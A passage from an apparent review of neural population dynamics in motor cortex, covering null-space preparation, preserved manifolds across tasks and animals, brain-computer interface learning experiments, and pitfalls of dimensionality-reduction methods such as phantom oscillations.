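In this account, preparation puts the population in the right starting state for the movement. The difficulty is that the same neurons are active during preparation and movement, yet the arm stays still during preparation. Older explanations held that preparatory activity is too weak to cross a threshold, or that a gate in the spinal cord blocks it.

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that motor cortex can be active before a reach without moving the arm because the activity changes in directions that leave the drive to the muscles unchanged. If a muscle's drive is the sum of two neurons' rates, m = r₁ + r₂, then raising one rate by 5 spikes per second and lowering the other by 5 does not change the drive, while raising both by 5 increases it by 10. The first change lies in an output-null direction and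 the second in an output-potent direction. When N neurons drive K muscles through fixed weights, the null directions span at least N − K dimensions, so most dimensions are null when there are many neurons and few muscles.

Kaufman and colleagues estimated the weights from the relation between neural and muscle activity. They found that the changes during preparation largely cancelled out, so motor cortex could prepare a reach without a separate gate. *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior*, an essay in The Transmitter, defends the manifold approach against critics who see no gain over single-neuron studies, and lists this result among the approach's first successes.

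If preparation sets the starting state, it should occur even when a monkey has no time to wait. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared cued reaches, self-initiated reaches, and quick, almost automatic reaches. In all three, activity appeared in the preparatory dimensions before the movement dimensions, though only a few tens of milliseconds before in the automatic reaches. The preparatory state for each reach direction was also similar across the three types.

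Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that the null-space account appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a region of the frontal cortex that controls smooth eye movements. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the movement, which should not happen if those changes lie in null directions. Darlington and Lisberger suggest that this region sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so its activity can rise without moving them. Their result limits how far the null-space account extends, but doesn't refute it for the arm.

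Reaching the correct null state may need control. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models the motor cortex and thalamus as a loop. When the model prepared as efficiently as possible, its activity briefly left the null directions, which would make the hand drift. Feedback through the loop could prevent this if the modellers penalised early movement, but a simple feedforward input could not.

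### One subspace for several tasks

For a flat subspace, the persistence test is whether the subspace keeps its orientation when the animal does something else. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, tested this in the hand area of three monkeys' motor cortex. In one set of tasks, the monkeys moved a cursor with the wrist by pushing against a fixed device, moving freely, or moving against an elastic load. In the other set, they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball and dropped it elsewhere.

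The arrays recorded 45 to 91 units per session. Single-unit activity differed greatly from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.15 between the wrist tasks and 0.11 between the grasping tasks. The 12 principal components that spanned each task's subspace explained 73% of the variance on average.

They then measured the principal angles between the subspaces. Two planes through the same point in ordinary space always share a line, so their smallest principal angle is zero, and the second is the angle between the planes. Two 12-dimensional subspaces have 12 such angles. The three smallest averaged 8.4°, 11.3° and 15.1°. In surrogate data that kept the activity's structure over time and across targets but not across neurons, the corresponding angles fell below about 31°, 39° and 45° in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

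The subspace from one task also captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own subspace did. Part of what the tasks shared was activity that followed the same course in each. In two monkeys, task-independent patterns accounted for 65.5% and 59.0% of the variance in the wrist tasks.

Gallego and colleagues attribute the shared subspace to the connections between the neurons. But the tasks are also similar, since they all use the hand and wrist. Almani and colleagues report that preparation and movement occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, even though the neurons and connections are the same. The connections therefore allow a wider range of activity than the results from these tasks alone suggest. Experiments in which monkeys learn to control a cursor with their neural activity directly test how much the connections constrain that activity.

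### Aligning different brains

Comparing two animals is harder, because electrodes in different monkeys record different neurons, so the axes of the two activity spaces do not correspond. Even if both monkeys' activity followed the same trajectory, it would appear with a different orientation and different proportions in each recording.

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* by using canonical correlation analysis. They reduced each recording to ten principal components and matched the reaches by target and time. The analysis then finds a weighted sum of the first animal's components and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over time. Next it finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on up to ten pairs.

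For example, suppose one animal's activity follows (cos ωt, sin ωt) and the other's follows (3 sin ωt, cos ωt). The trajectories look different, but swapping and rescaling the axes turns one into the other, so both canonical correlations are 1. If the second animal's activity went around twice as fast, both correlations over a full cycle would be 0, because the method can rotate, stretch and shear a trajectory but cannot change its timing.

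Three monkeys reached for eight targets in 21 sessions, which gave 126 pairs of sessions from different animals. The four strongest correlations between different monkeys' neural activity were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from one monkey in one session, and far higher than those for randomly chosen stretches of behaviour. A decoder trained to predict hand movements from one monkey's aligned activity worked almost as well on a second monkey as a decoder trained on the second monkey's own activity. It did much worse without alignment.

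The similarity could have come from sensory feedback, since similar arms making similar movements send back similar signals. Safaie and colleagues therefore analysed the delay before the movement, while the arm was still. The alignment between two monkeys was just as good, and a classifier trained on one monkey could read the other's intended target. They also found preserved activity across mice that pulled a joystick, both in motor cortex and in the striatum, a deeper structure that does not connect directly to the spinal cord. The correlations were lower in mice, whose movements were also more variable.

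Another worry is that any two systems that produce the same movements would align. To test this, the group trained pairs of recurrent networks to produce the same output while penalising similarity in their internal activity. The pairs behaved alike but aligned poorly, so similar behaviour does not guarantee similar activity. The group attributes the match between animals to a shared plan of brain development. The networks show that other solutions are possible, but not how often an animal would learn one.

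In 2020, some of the same researchers used the same approach to align recordings from individual monkeys over periods of up to two years, during which the electrodes picked up changing sets of neurons. After the alignment, a decoder trained on an early day still worked on later days.

Strict tasks may make these findings easier to obtain. In *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats*, Melbaum, Russo and colleagues (2022) let six rats wander, groom, rear and drink freely in 106 sessions over three months. They used a nonlinear method that places moments with similar activity close together. In about 55% of the sessions they examined, this produced a curved, saddle-like surface with rest and movement in separate regions. After aligning these surfaces, they could decode the type of behaviour across sessions and across rats. They ran the decoding on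 48 sessions chosen for a clear saddle and enough movement-related neurons, so the result comes from better recordings than is typical.

### What else could rotate

The rotations have attracted more criticism than the shared subspaces. One objection is that they might arise simply because firing rates change smoothly, neurons are correlated, and similar reaches evoke similar responses. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) tested this in *Structure in neural population recordings* by generating artificial data sets that kept the real data's covariance over time, between neurons and between conditions, but were otherwise as random as possible. Linear dynamics fitted the motor cortex data better than the artificial data. The fit to such artificial data is still far from zero, though, so a rotation plot means little without this baseline.

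Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*. They reanalysed the 218 units and 108 reaches from one of Churchland's monkeys and sorted the units by the time of their peak activity. The units fired in roughly the same order in every reach. When neurons peak one after another, their joint activity traces a curved path, much as the activity of two neurons with offset cosine tuning traces a circle.

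To show that jPCA can return circles without anything specific to motor cortex, they simulated 218 neurons with one bump of activity each. The bumps had random heights, and each neuron fired slightly later than the one before. At first jPCA returned only noise. It returned circles when they delayed the whole sequence by 150 milliseconds in half of the conditions, but not when all the neurons fired together.

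The simulation shows that jPCA can find rotations without any connections between neurons. It is less clear whether this explains the monkey data. The subtraction in step 2 removes whatever is the same in every reach, including a fixed sequence. The simulation produced circles only when timing differed greatly between reaches, whereas Churchland and colleagues had aligned their data to the start of the movement.

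Lebedev and colleagues also object to subtracting the average across reaches, because the rule dx/dt = Mx should describe the real firing rates. The subtraction is justified in one case, when the dynamics are linear and every reach receives the same input u(t). Then dr/dt = Mr + u(t) for each reach and for their average r̄, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the input, leaving d(r − r̄)/dt = M(r − r̄). But this justification implies that the motor cortex receives a strong shared input whose source the model leaves out. Almani and colleagues describe such a signal, a large change in activity at the cue to move that does not depend on the reach.

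*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) extends the idea of a sequence to waves of activity, which reach neurons one after another as they cross the cortex. The study also notes that researchers have applied jPCA to the visual and prefrontal cortex of monkeys, the auditory cortex of mice and a temporal region in humans. Because the method is used so widely beyond motor cortex, a rotation alone is not enough to identify a generator of movement.

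Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) found evidence for dynamics without relying on jPCA, in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*. They arranged the data in a three-dimensional array of neurons, conditions and times. If every neuron mixes a few external variables, a few basic patterns suffice to describe all the neurons. If linear dynamics generate the activity instead, each reach is a mixture of a few basic responses, one for each coordinate of the starting state, so a few patterns suffice to describe all the reaches. Of the models they tested, only the dynamical ones matched the structure of the motor cortex data.

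But dynamics of this kind need not arise within motor cortex. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained a network to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles, using signals about the joints and muscles that arrived 50 milliseconds late. The network learned to reach and to correct the arm's position after a push, and its activity rotated in both tasks. The activity also rotated in a version trained without connections between neurons in the same layer, which could produce changing output only from changing input.

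| Activity in the task with a push to the arm | Variance in the rate of change that a rotation explains (R²) |
|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 |
| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 |
| Monkeys' joint angles and speeds | 0.38–0.54 |
| Monkeys' muscles | 0.02–0.09 |

Feedback from the joints can supply a rotation because a joint's angle and speed, like a pendulum's, are about a quarter of a cycle apart when the joint swings out and back. When the network received the hand's position and speed in space instead of the joints' angles and speeds, the rotational fit in the task with a push fell from 0.55 to 0.20.

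The same ambiguity arises with the unconnected relay cells that trace a ring. Part of the rotation probably has a central source, because the activity in Churchland and colleagues' recordings changed for about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved, too early for feedback from the movement. But they did not claim that motor cortex produces the rotation on its own, and they left open whether the circuit includes the spinal cord and deeper brain structures. Kalidindi and colleagues also allow for both intrinsic connections and feedback, and note that motor cortex activity does not seem to rotate during grasping.

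Almani and colleagues describe current work that combines the two accounts in one model, in which a network controls a detailed simulation of muscles and bones. The open problems they name are circuits that span several brain regions and how much anatomical detail the models need.

Disturbing the activity directly would distinguish between the accounts better than recording it. The review describes an experiment in which researchers used light to disturb a frontal motor area in mice waiting to lick left or right. The activity quickly returned to the state for the planned side or jumped to the state for the other. This suggests two separate stable states, maintained with the help of outside input, rather than a continuous set of states.

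## Brain-computer interface experiments on what activity can be learned

The recordings of Gallego and colleagues did not show how much the connections in motor cortex restrict its activity. A more direct test is to reward an animal for activity it does not normally produce and see whether the animal can learn to produce it.

In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record neurons in motor cortex, and a program called a decoder turns their activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. During an ordinary reach, researchers record a tiny fraction of the neurons that control the arm and don't know exactly how each one affects the muscles. With an interface, the experimenter decides which neurons move the cursor and how, as Galgali and Mante point out in *Set in one’s thoughts*. The experimenter can therefore calculate which population activity vectors would succeed, change the decoder,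 and see whether the monkey finds the vectors that succeed with the new one. The monkey still has to produce the activity itself, whereas researchers who steer a language model along a curve insert the new activations directly.

### Two ways to change the decoder

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues used this method with two rhesus monkeys in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). Each monkey had 96 electrodes in the arm area of primary motor cortex, of which 85 to 91 gave usable signals on a given day. The researchers treated the spikes on each electrode as one unit. The monkeys moved the cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets for a juice reward, and their hands hardly moved.

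Each day began with about 80 calibration trials, from which the group estimated the manifold. They counted spikes in windows of 45 milliseconds, put all the units on the same scale, and fitted the model

u = Λz + noise.

Here u is the list of spike counts and z is a list of ten numbers called factors. Each column of the matrix Λ is a pattern of units whose activity rises and falls together. The manifold is the flat ten-dimensional subspace that these columns span. The method, factor analysis, resembles principal component analysis but separates the variation that units share from the noise in each unit.

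The decoder worked in two steps. It estimated the factors from the spike counts and then computed the cursor's velocity v from the factors and the previous velocity:

z(t) = βu(t)

v(t) = Av(t − 1) + Bz(t).

The matrices A, B and β came from the calibration data, so the monkeys could use this "intuitive" mapping almost perfectly from the start. The group then changed the mapping in one of two ways. A within-manifold change shuffled the ten factors before the second step, so the usual activity patterns still moved the cursor, but in different directions. An outside-manifold change shuffled the units before the first step, so good control required units to vary together in ways they normally did not.

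Ten factors can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways, and 90 units in far more. For each candidate shuffle, the researchers predicted how the monkey's existing activity would move the cursor. They chose one from those that turned the cursor's direction by a moderate angle, typically between 20° and 44°. This made shuffling factors and shuffling units about equally disruptive at first.

### A three-neuron example

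Suppose an interface records three neurons and controls the cursor's speed along a line. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the neurons' firing rates relative to their averages. The neurons normally produce only mixtures of two patterns, A = (2, −1, 2) and B = (−1, 2, 2). In pattern A, neurons 1 and 3 fire more than usual while neuron 2 fires less. The mixtures form a plane, which is the manifold, and the pattern C = (2, 2, −1) is perpendicular to it.

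| Mapping | Cursor speed | Speed from A | Speed from B | Speed from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | (2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃)/9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-manifold change | (−x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃)/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside-manifold change | (2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)/9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the within-manifold change, the monkey must use B where it used A, and it already produces B. After the outside-manifold change, the weights of neurons 2 and 3 are swapped, and no mixture of A and B moves the cursor. To move it, the monkey would have to raise the activity of neurons 1 and 2 while lowering that of neuron 3, a combination these neurons never produce. The real experiment used milder changes, because the researchers chose mappings under which the old activity still moved the cursor.

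### What monkeys learned in a day

In each session, a monkey used the intuitive mapping for 250 or 400 trials, a changed mapping for 400 or 600 trials, and then the intuitive mapping again for 200. The researchers scored learning by combining the success rate with the time taken to reach the target. A score of 0 meant no improvement after the initial drop in performance, and 1 meant a full return to the earlier level.

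The monkeys largely regained control of the cursor across 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but their performance mostly stayed poor across 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. In both monkeys, the time to reach targets improved significantly more after within-manifold changes. The difference in success rate was clear in one monkey and fell just short of significance in the other.

After practising a within-manifold change, the monkeys were briefly worse at the intuitive mapping when it came back. Such an aftereffect is a common sign of learning. It was larger than the aftereffect of outside-manifold changes, although this difference was again significant in only one monkey.

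The group checked several other reasons why outside-manifold changes might be harder to learn. The initial drop in performance, the angle between the old and new mappings, and the change needed in each unit's tuning were all similar for the two kinds of change. In the first monkey, the outside-manifold changes involved an average of 39 units, so the monkey had more dimensions to search than the manifold's ten. For the second monkey, the researchers shuffled ten groups of units instead, so both kinds of change had the same number of possible shuffles, but the difference in learning remained.

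The choice of ten dimensions probably had little effect on the result. The estimated number of dimensions varied from 4 to 16 across days and averaged 9.8, and the ten-dimensional model fitted nearly as well as the best one. The calibration task was simple, so the true manifold probably has more dimensions. Some changes that the group classed as outside the manifold may therefore have been inside it, which could explain why the monkeys learned a few of them. Such errors would make the two conditions look more alike, so they can't explain why the monkeys learned better in one than in the other.

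The experiment measured whether the monkeys could deliberately move their neural activity off the manifold, for a reward, within a few hours. It did not push the activity off the manifold to test whether it would return. The manifold estimated from the morning's calibration predicted what a monkey would fail to learn later that day, so it is more than a convenient way to plot the data.

### Reusing old patterns

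The monkeys might have learned the within-manifold changes by producing new mixtures of the familiar patterns, or by using old mixtures for new purposes. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, examined 48 such sessions from three monkeys, two of which were also in the earlier study. They compared the last 50 trials before the change with the best 50 trials after it.

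Suppose that, in the three-neuron example, the amount of A had varied between −10 and 10 and the amount of B between −3 and 3. After the within-manifold change, the best strategy would be to stretch the range of B to ±10, which would restore the cursor's full speed. Golub and colleagues call this realignment. In a second strategy, rescaling, the monkey would vary a pattern more if the new mapping had weakened its effect on the cursor, and less if the mapping had strengthened it. In a third, reassociation, the monkey would keep the same range of patterns and only change which patterns it uses for which movement. The amount of B would then never exceed 3, and the cursor would never move faster than 3.

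For each strategy, the researchers calculated the activity that would give the best performance within realistic limits on firing rates and noise. The recordings matched reassociation. Across all movements, the set of activity patterns was nearly the same before and after learning, but the monkeys used some patterns for different targets. In one session, a monkey using the intuitive mapping hit every target, taking 0.88 seconds on average. After the mapping changed, its success rate fell to 18% and then recovered to 100%, but it still needed 1.88 seconds per target. Reassociation predicts this incomplete recovery, whereas realignment would have made the monkeys much faster.

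Golub and colleagues calculated that realignment could also have produced the observed improvement if the patterns for each movement had shifted only about 15% of the way towards full realignment. But the patterns changed much more than that, in the way reassociation predicts. The data did show a slight trend towards realignment, so realignment may have played a minor part.

The monkeys might not have tried hard enough to produce new patterns. Galgali and Mante consider this possibility hard to exclude but unlikely, because the monkeys reused the old patterns in the ways that gave the most accurate movements.

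Learning can also change neural activity without changing how the cursor moves. *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig and colleagues, 2024) describes monkeys that learned a new mapping and then returned to a familiar one. Their activity during the familiar task had changed in a way that also suited the new mapping, with no loss of performance. This is possible because the decoder converts ten factors into two components of velocity, so activity can vary along eight dimensions of the manifold without affecting the cursor. Similarly, preparatory activity can vary in output-null directions without moving the arm.

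### New patterns after days of practice

Sadtler and colleagues suggested that monkeys might learn outside-manifold changes if they practised for several days, and Emily Oby and colleagues tested this in 2019. Bownds (2019), in *Re-skilling the brain*, reports that over several days the monkeys began to produce new patterns of activity that let them control the cursor. The manifold therefore limits what motor cortex can learn in hours, but longer practice can overcome that limit.

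Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes the link between the new patterns and the new ability as causal. This claim is easier to support with the interface than for an ordinary skill such as playing the piano, because the decoder determines how every recorded pattern affects the cursor. The interface does not show what changed in the brain to make the new patterns possible. Connections within motor cortex could have changed, or other regions could have learned to send it different input.

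### Changing the order of the patterns

Reassociation uses familiar patterns, but it doesn't show whether a monkey can produce them in a new order. The dynamical account of reaching suggests that this would be hard, because each state determines the next. Oby and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They identified the natural time courses of activity in motor cortex, then used an interface to challenge monkeys to violate them, including by producing one in reverse.

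The equation dr/dt = f(r) + u from the previous section shows why this is difficult. Without the input u, the state r moves in the direction f(r). To retrace the same path backwards at the same speed, it has to move in the direction −f(r) instead. This requires the input

u = −2f(r)

at every point on the path. The input must cancel the circuit's own drive and then supply an equally strong drive in the opposite direction. Every state on the path is familiar and lies on the manifold, so the manifold's shape alone would not prevent the reversal.

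Carnegie Mellon University reports that the monkeys could not change the sequence of neural activity, even when they saw feedback on how to do so and could earn a reward for it. This is evidence that motor cortex is constrained in the order of its states as well as in their range. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary by Orsborn (2025), describes the time courses as unable to change rapidly, which leaves open whether longer training would help, as it did for new patterns.

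The time courses are not completely fixed. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who made cursor movements lasting from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. During the long movements, activity in motor cortex was sustained, as though its dynamics had paused. This is consistent with the result in monkeys, because in the equation above, holding the state still takes an input of −f(r), half the input needed to reverse its motion.

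### Wiring, error signals or inputs

The experiments show that a constraint exists, but not what causes it. It may exist because new patterns need larger changes to the connections between neurons. Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar simulated networks of spiking neurons to find out which changes a monkey's brain would need. *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019) reports that, in their simulations, reorganising existing patterns within the manifold was easy and needed smaller changes to the connections than learning patterns outside it.

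In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) reached a different conclusion with a recurrent network that learned the cursor task. After each change to the decoder, the network adjusted its connections to reduce the error in the cursor's velocity. This required a feedback signal that converted the cursor's error into an error for each neuron. They first gave the network the correct conversion, calculated from the decoder. Across 20 networks, learning then worked equally well for within-manifold and outside-manifold changes, and the connections changed by about the same amount in both cases.

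A brain has no access to the decoder, so Feulner and Clopath then made the feedback less accurate. When the conversion was moderately noisy, or the feedback reached only some neurons, the networks learned within-manifold changes better than outside-manifold ones. The same happened when only some of the connections could change, because the fixed connections kept the activity close to the original manifold. Wiring therefore constrained learning in the model only when much of it was fixed.

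They also tested whether a network could work out the correct feedback by comparing its activity with the cursor's movements. This succeeded for within-manifold changes, and six trials worked almost as well as 50. It failed for outside-manifold changes because, as in the three-neuron example, the cursor's movements provide no information about which neurons to adjust if no familiar mixture moves the cursor. For these changes, the model could learn the feedback only when the researchers introduced the new mapping in small steps, which resembles the gradual training that monkeys received over several days.

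This model explains both the failure within a day and the success after several, but its match to the monkeys is not evidence that they learned by changing connections in motor cortex. A later model, from *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), also had larger errors after outside-manifold changes. But its performance did not drop after a within-manifold change, whereas the monkeys' did, so it omits some of the difficulty they faced.

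Another possibility is that learning within a day changes only the input to motor cortex. Feulner and Clopath cite a model of this kind by Menendez and Latham. For example, if a monkey's usual command for a leftward reach now moves the cursor up, the monkey could learn to use that command whenever the target is above. Galgali and Mante similarly suggest that, in reassociation, the input that sets the starting state of motor cortex could change while the connections within it stay the same. Realignment would require changes to those connections, which are harder to learn because it is unclear how much each connection contributed to an error.

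The monkeys' failure to reverse the natural time course gives some support to the explanations based on wiring and inputs, because they could see what they had to change. But the feedback on the screen didn't show which neurons should fire more or less, so this result doesn't rule out a poor error signal. Separating the three explanations would require measuring the strength of the connections and recording the neurons in other regions that send input to motor cortex, and the electrodes did neither.

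## Methods for finding shapes in recordings, and how they mislead

The interface experiments depended on an estimate of the manifold. Sadtler and colleagues fitted a flat ten-dimensional subspace to each morning's activity, and another method might have classed some of their decoder changes differently. The rings and tori in earlier sections also come from algorithms, and each algorithm preserves some properties of the point cloud but distorts others.

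### What the main methods preserve

| Method | Assumption | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | The structure lies in the flat directions with the most variance | Variance | Directions with little variance |
| Isomap | Points close together in the space are also close along the manifold | Distances along the manifold | Straight-line distances across it |
| UMAP | The same, with points spread evenly over the manifold | Which points are neighbours | Density and most long distances |
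| CEBRA | The researcher knows which moments should look alike | What distinguishes those moments from others | Variation among moments treated as alike |
| MARBLE | Nearby states move in similar ways | Local patterns of movement | Where in the space the movement happens |

Principal component analysis uses only the neurons' variances and covariances, so very different clouds of points can give the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with a single blob, a set of separate blobs and the outline of a dinosaur.

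Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and takes the distance between any two points to be the shortest route through the links. It then places the points in a flat space so that straight-line distances match those routes as closely as possible. The result depends on how many neighbours each point gets. If the points lie along a horseshoe, Isomap can unroll them into a line when each point has only a few neighbours. With too many, some links jump the gap between the two ends, and Isomap produces a ring instead.

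UMAP also starts from links between neighbours, but it rescales distances separately around each point so that sparse and dense regions are treated alike. It then arranges the points, usually in two or three dimensions, by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Points that are close in the picture were usually neighbours in the recording, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. A different starting arrangement can give a different picture of the same data.

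*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA, which trains a neural network to turn the activity at each moment into a short vector. The researcher chooses pairs of moments that should get similar vectors, such as moments close together in time or when the animal faced the same way. Training moves the vectors in these pairs closer together and pushes those of randomly chosen moments apart. Dyer and Kording caution that the choice of pairs affects the result of such methods. If the pairs come from the measured heading, the network learns to arrange moments by heading and to ignore other variables, such as running speed. A ring in the output then shows that the heading can be read from the activity, which is a weaker finding than that the activity itself forms a ring.

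MARBLE, which Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues published in 2025, estimates which way the activity moves next from each recorded state. A neural network then summarises how the activity moves in a small region around that state. Two recordings count as similar if their activity flows in similar ways, even if the electrodes picked up different neurons. The researcher has to group trials in which the dynamics should be the same.

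None of these methods can separate a mixture of cell populations by itself. When Hermansen and colleagues applied UMAP and CEBRA to all 483 grid cells from Gardner's rat R, they got no recognisable shape. Three-dimensional plots of the 75 cells whose barcode has three loops were no clearer, because a torus described by three angles does not fit into three-dimensional space without crossing itself.

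### One angle, two coordinates

The eight-neuron ring from the first section shows how principal component analysis, a linear method, represents a circular variable. When the head faces θ, the first two principal components are 20 cos θ and 20 sin θ, and each accounts for half of the variance. Neither component alone gives the heading. The first is 10 at both 60° and 300°, and only the second, which is 17.3 at 60° and −17.3 at 300°, distinguishes them. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would capture the variance equally well, so the individual axes have no meaning.

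No method can represent a ring with a single flat coordinate. Fitting the ring onto a line means either folding it, which gives two headings the same value, or cutting it, which puts 359° and 0° at opposite ends. Isomap therefore also needs two coordinates, but it works better than principal component analysis when tuning is narrow. With tuning curves 15° wide, the first two principal components capture only 32% of the variance. Isomap measures distances along the ring however it bends, so for an evenly sampled ring its first two coordinates always form a circle, which accounts for 81% of the variance in Isomap's map. To recover the heading, the researcher converts the two coordinates into an angle or uses a method that assigns angles directly, such as persistent cohomology.

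### Waves from unrelated neurons

Principal component analysis can also produce a loop from unrelated neurons. Maxwell Shinn described the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which Dyer and Kording comment on. One cause is that signals change smoothly over time.

Suppose that the firing rates of many neurons drift independently, each as a random walk. At every time step, the population activity vector moves by a random amount:

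x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t).

Firing rates change little over short intervals, so moments close together in time have similar rate vectors, and the similarity between two moments depends mainly on the time between them. The principal components are the time courses that best summarise the table of similarities between all pairs of moments. If these similarities depend only on the time between moments, the best time courses are sines and cosines.

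Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for long random walks in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Over n steps, the kth component follows

cos(πkt/n)

and holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component completes half a cycle over the whole recording and holds 61% of the variance. The second completes one cycle and holds 15%. A researcher who saw two smooth components with 76% of the variance might conclude that two hidden signals drive the population, although every neuron wandered on its own.

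Plotting the components against each other also produces curves that can look like meaningful structure. The second component plotted against the first is a parabola, because cos 2φ = 2 cos² φ − 1. Other pairs trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures drawn by two oscillations at right angles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its components closely matched the predicted curves.

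If each neuron's firing rate still wanders independently but ends the trial where it started, the first two components are a cosine and a sine. Each completes one cycle per trial and holds 30% of the variance. Plotted against each other, they form a closed ring much like that of the head-direction cells, but this ring represents only the time since the trial began.

Small differences in timing are another cause. If neurons fire the same bump of activity s(t) with slightly different delays δ, each one's activity is approximately

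s(t) − δ s′(t),

where s′ is the slope of the bump. The main components are the bump and its slope. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of an oscillation. A report on zebrafish larvae, *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020), describes sine-like components of this kind and attributes them to averaging signals with small offsets before the analysis. Lebedev and colleagues' objection to the motor cortex rotations concerns a similar effect, in which neurons peak one after another.

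In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies hold more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes this pattern, then checks for it in an artificial network that had learned properties of atomic nuclei. The components of the network's representation of proton number separated even numbers from odd ones, which smoothness alone would not produce.

### Shuffles that catch the artefact

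The usual safeguard is to repeat the analysis on null data, which preserve some properties of the recording and randomise the rest. If the null data give the same result, the preserved properties are enough to explain it. The choice of null data therefore determines whether the test can catch a phantom oscillation.

| Null data | What it preserves | Result for neurons that wander independently |
|---|---|---|
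| Shuffle each neuron's time windows | How often each firing rate occurs | No waves, so the artefact looks real |
| Shift each neuron's whole recording by a random time | Each neuron's smoothness | Waves again, which exposes the artefact |
| Randomise the phases of each neuron's frequencies | Each neuron's smoothness | Waves again |
| Generate data with matched covariances | Covariance over time, between neurons and between conditions | Waves again |

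The first kind is common because it is easy to make, but it destroys the smoothness that causes the waves. Gardner and colleagues used the second kind to test the grid-cell torus. *Linking local and large-scale salient events with oscillatory and broadband arrhythmic activities* applies similar reasoning to recordings from resting people, and tests whether the smoothness of each signal is enough to explain sudden events across the brain.

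A shuffle can preserve too little in other ways. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that randomising time points preserves the dimensionality of the data but not their smoothness, while randomising task conditions does the reverse. Both properties limit how much a representation can change within a trial, so the study needed null data that preserved both.

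The surrogate data that Elsayed and Cunningham used to test the motor cortex rotations belong in the last row. Other groups have adopted the method. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses it to test whether rotations in the neural activity of people with paralysis are surprising, given how smooth that activity is. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* uses it to check whether components that seem to follow the evidence for a decision merely reflect the tuning of single neurons.

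Whether a pattern passes a test against surrogate data also depends on how many neurons are analyzed. Kalidindi and colleagues found rotations in neural activity that were significant against surrogate data. The rotations were no longer significant when they kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or joint signals.

### Too many dimensions from ordinary tuning

Principal component analysis can also hide a simple shape by spreading it over many components, as it does with the narrowly tuned rings of the first section. De and Chaudhuri derive the number of components using mathematics similar to that of the phantom waves. If neurons have identical tuning curves centred on different preferred values, the covariance between two neurons depends only on the distance between those values. The components are therefore also waves, but across the neurons' preferred values.

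For Gaussian tuning curves of width σ, measured as a fraction of the variable's range, the variance of the wave with p cycles is proportional to

exp(−4π²σ²p²).

This falls slowly with p for narrow curves, just as a short click contains more frequencies than a long hum. With several variables, each component combines one wave per variable, and the number of combinations multiplies. For tuning curves one tenth as wide as the range of each variable, the formula gives these counts:

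| Intrinsic dimension | Components that hold 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | about 130 |
| 4 | about 700 |

The overcount is modest for head-direction cells because their tuning is broad, but it is larger for hippocampal place cells, which can respond in less than 1% of a large environment. Recording more neurons or averaging over more trials would not reduce it, since the calculation already assumes no noise.

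Multiplicative tuning, like narrow tuning, can increase the number of components. For example, attention can multiply a neuron's response to a stimulus without changing which stimulus the neuron prefers. De and Chaudhuri show that when tuning to several variables combines by multiplication, the number of components is roughly the product of the numbers for each variable. It therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if every neuron responds to most stimuli.

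### Why estimates of dimension disagree

Other methods estimate the intrinsic dimension directly, from the distances between points. On a line, doubling a small radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in D dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^D. But the number of points needed to measure this growth rises exponentially with D.

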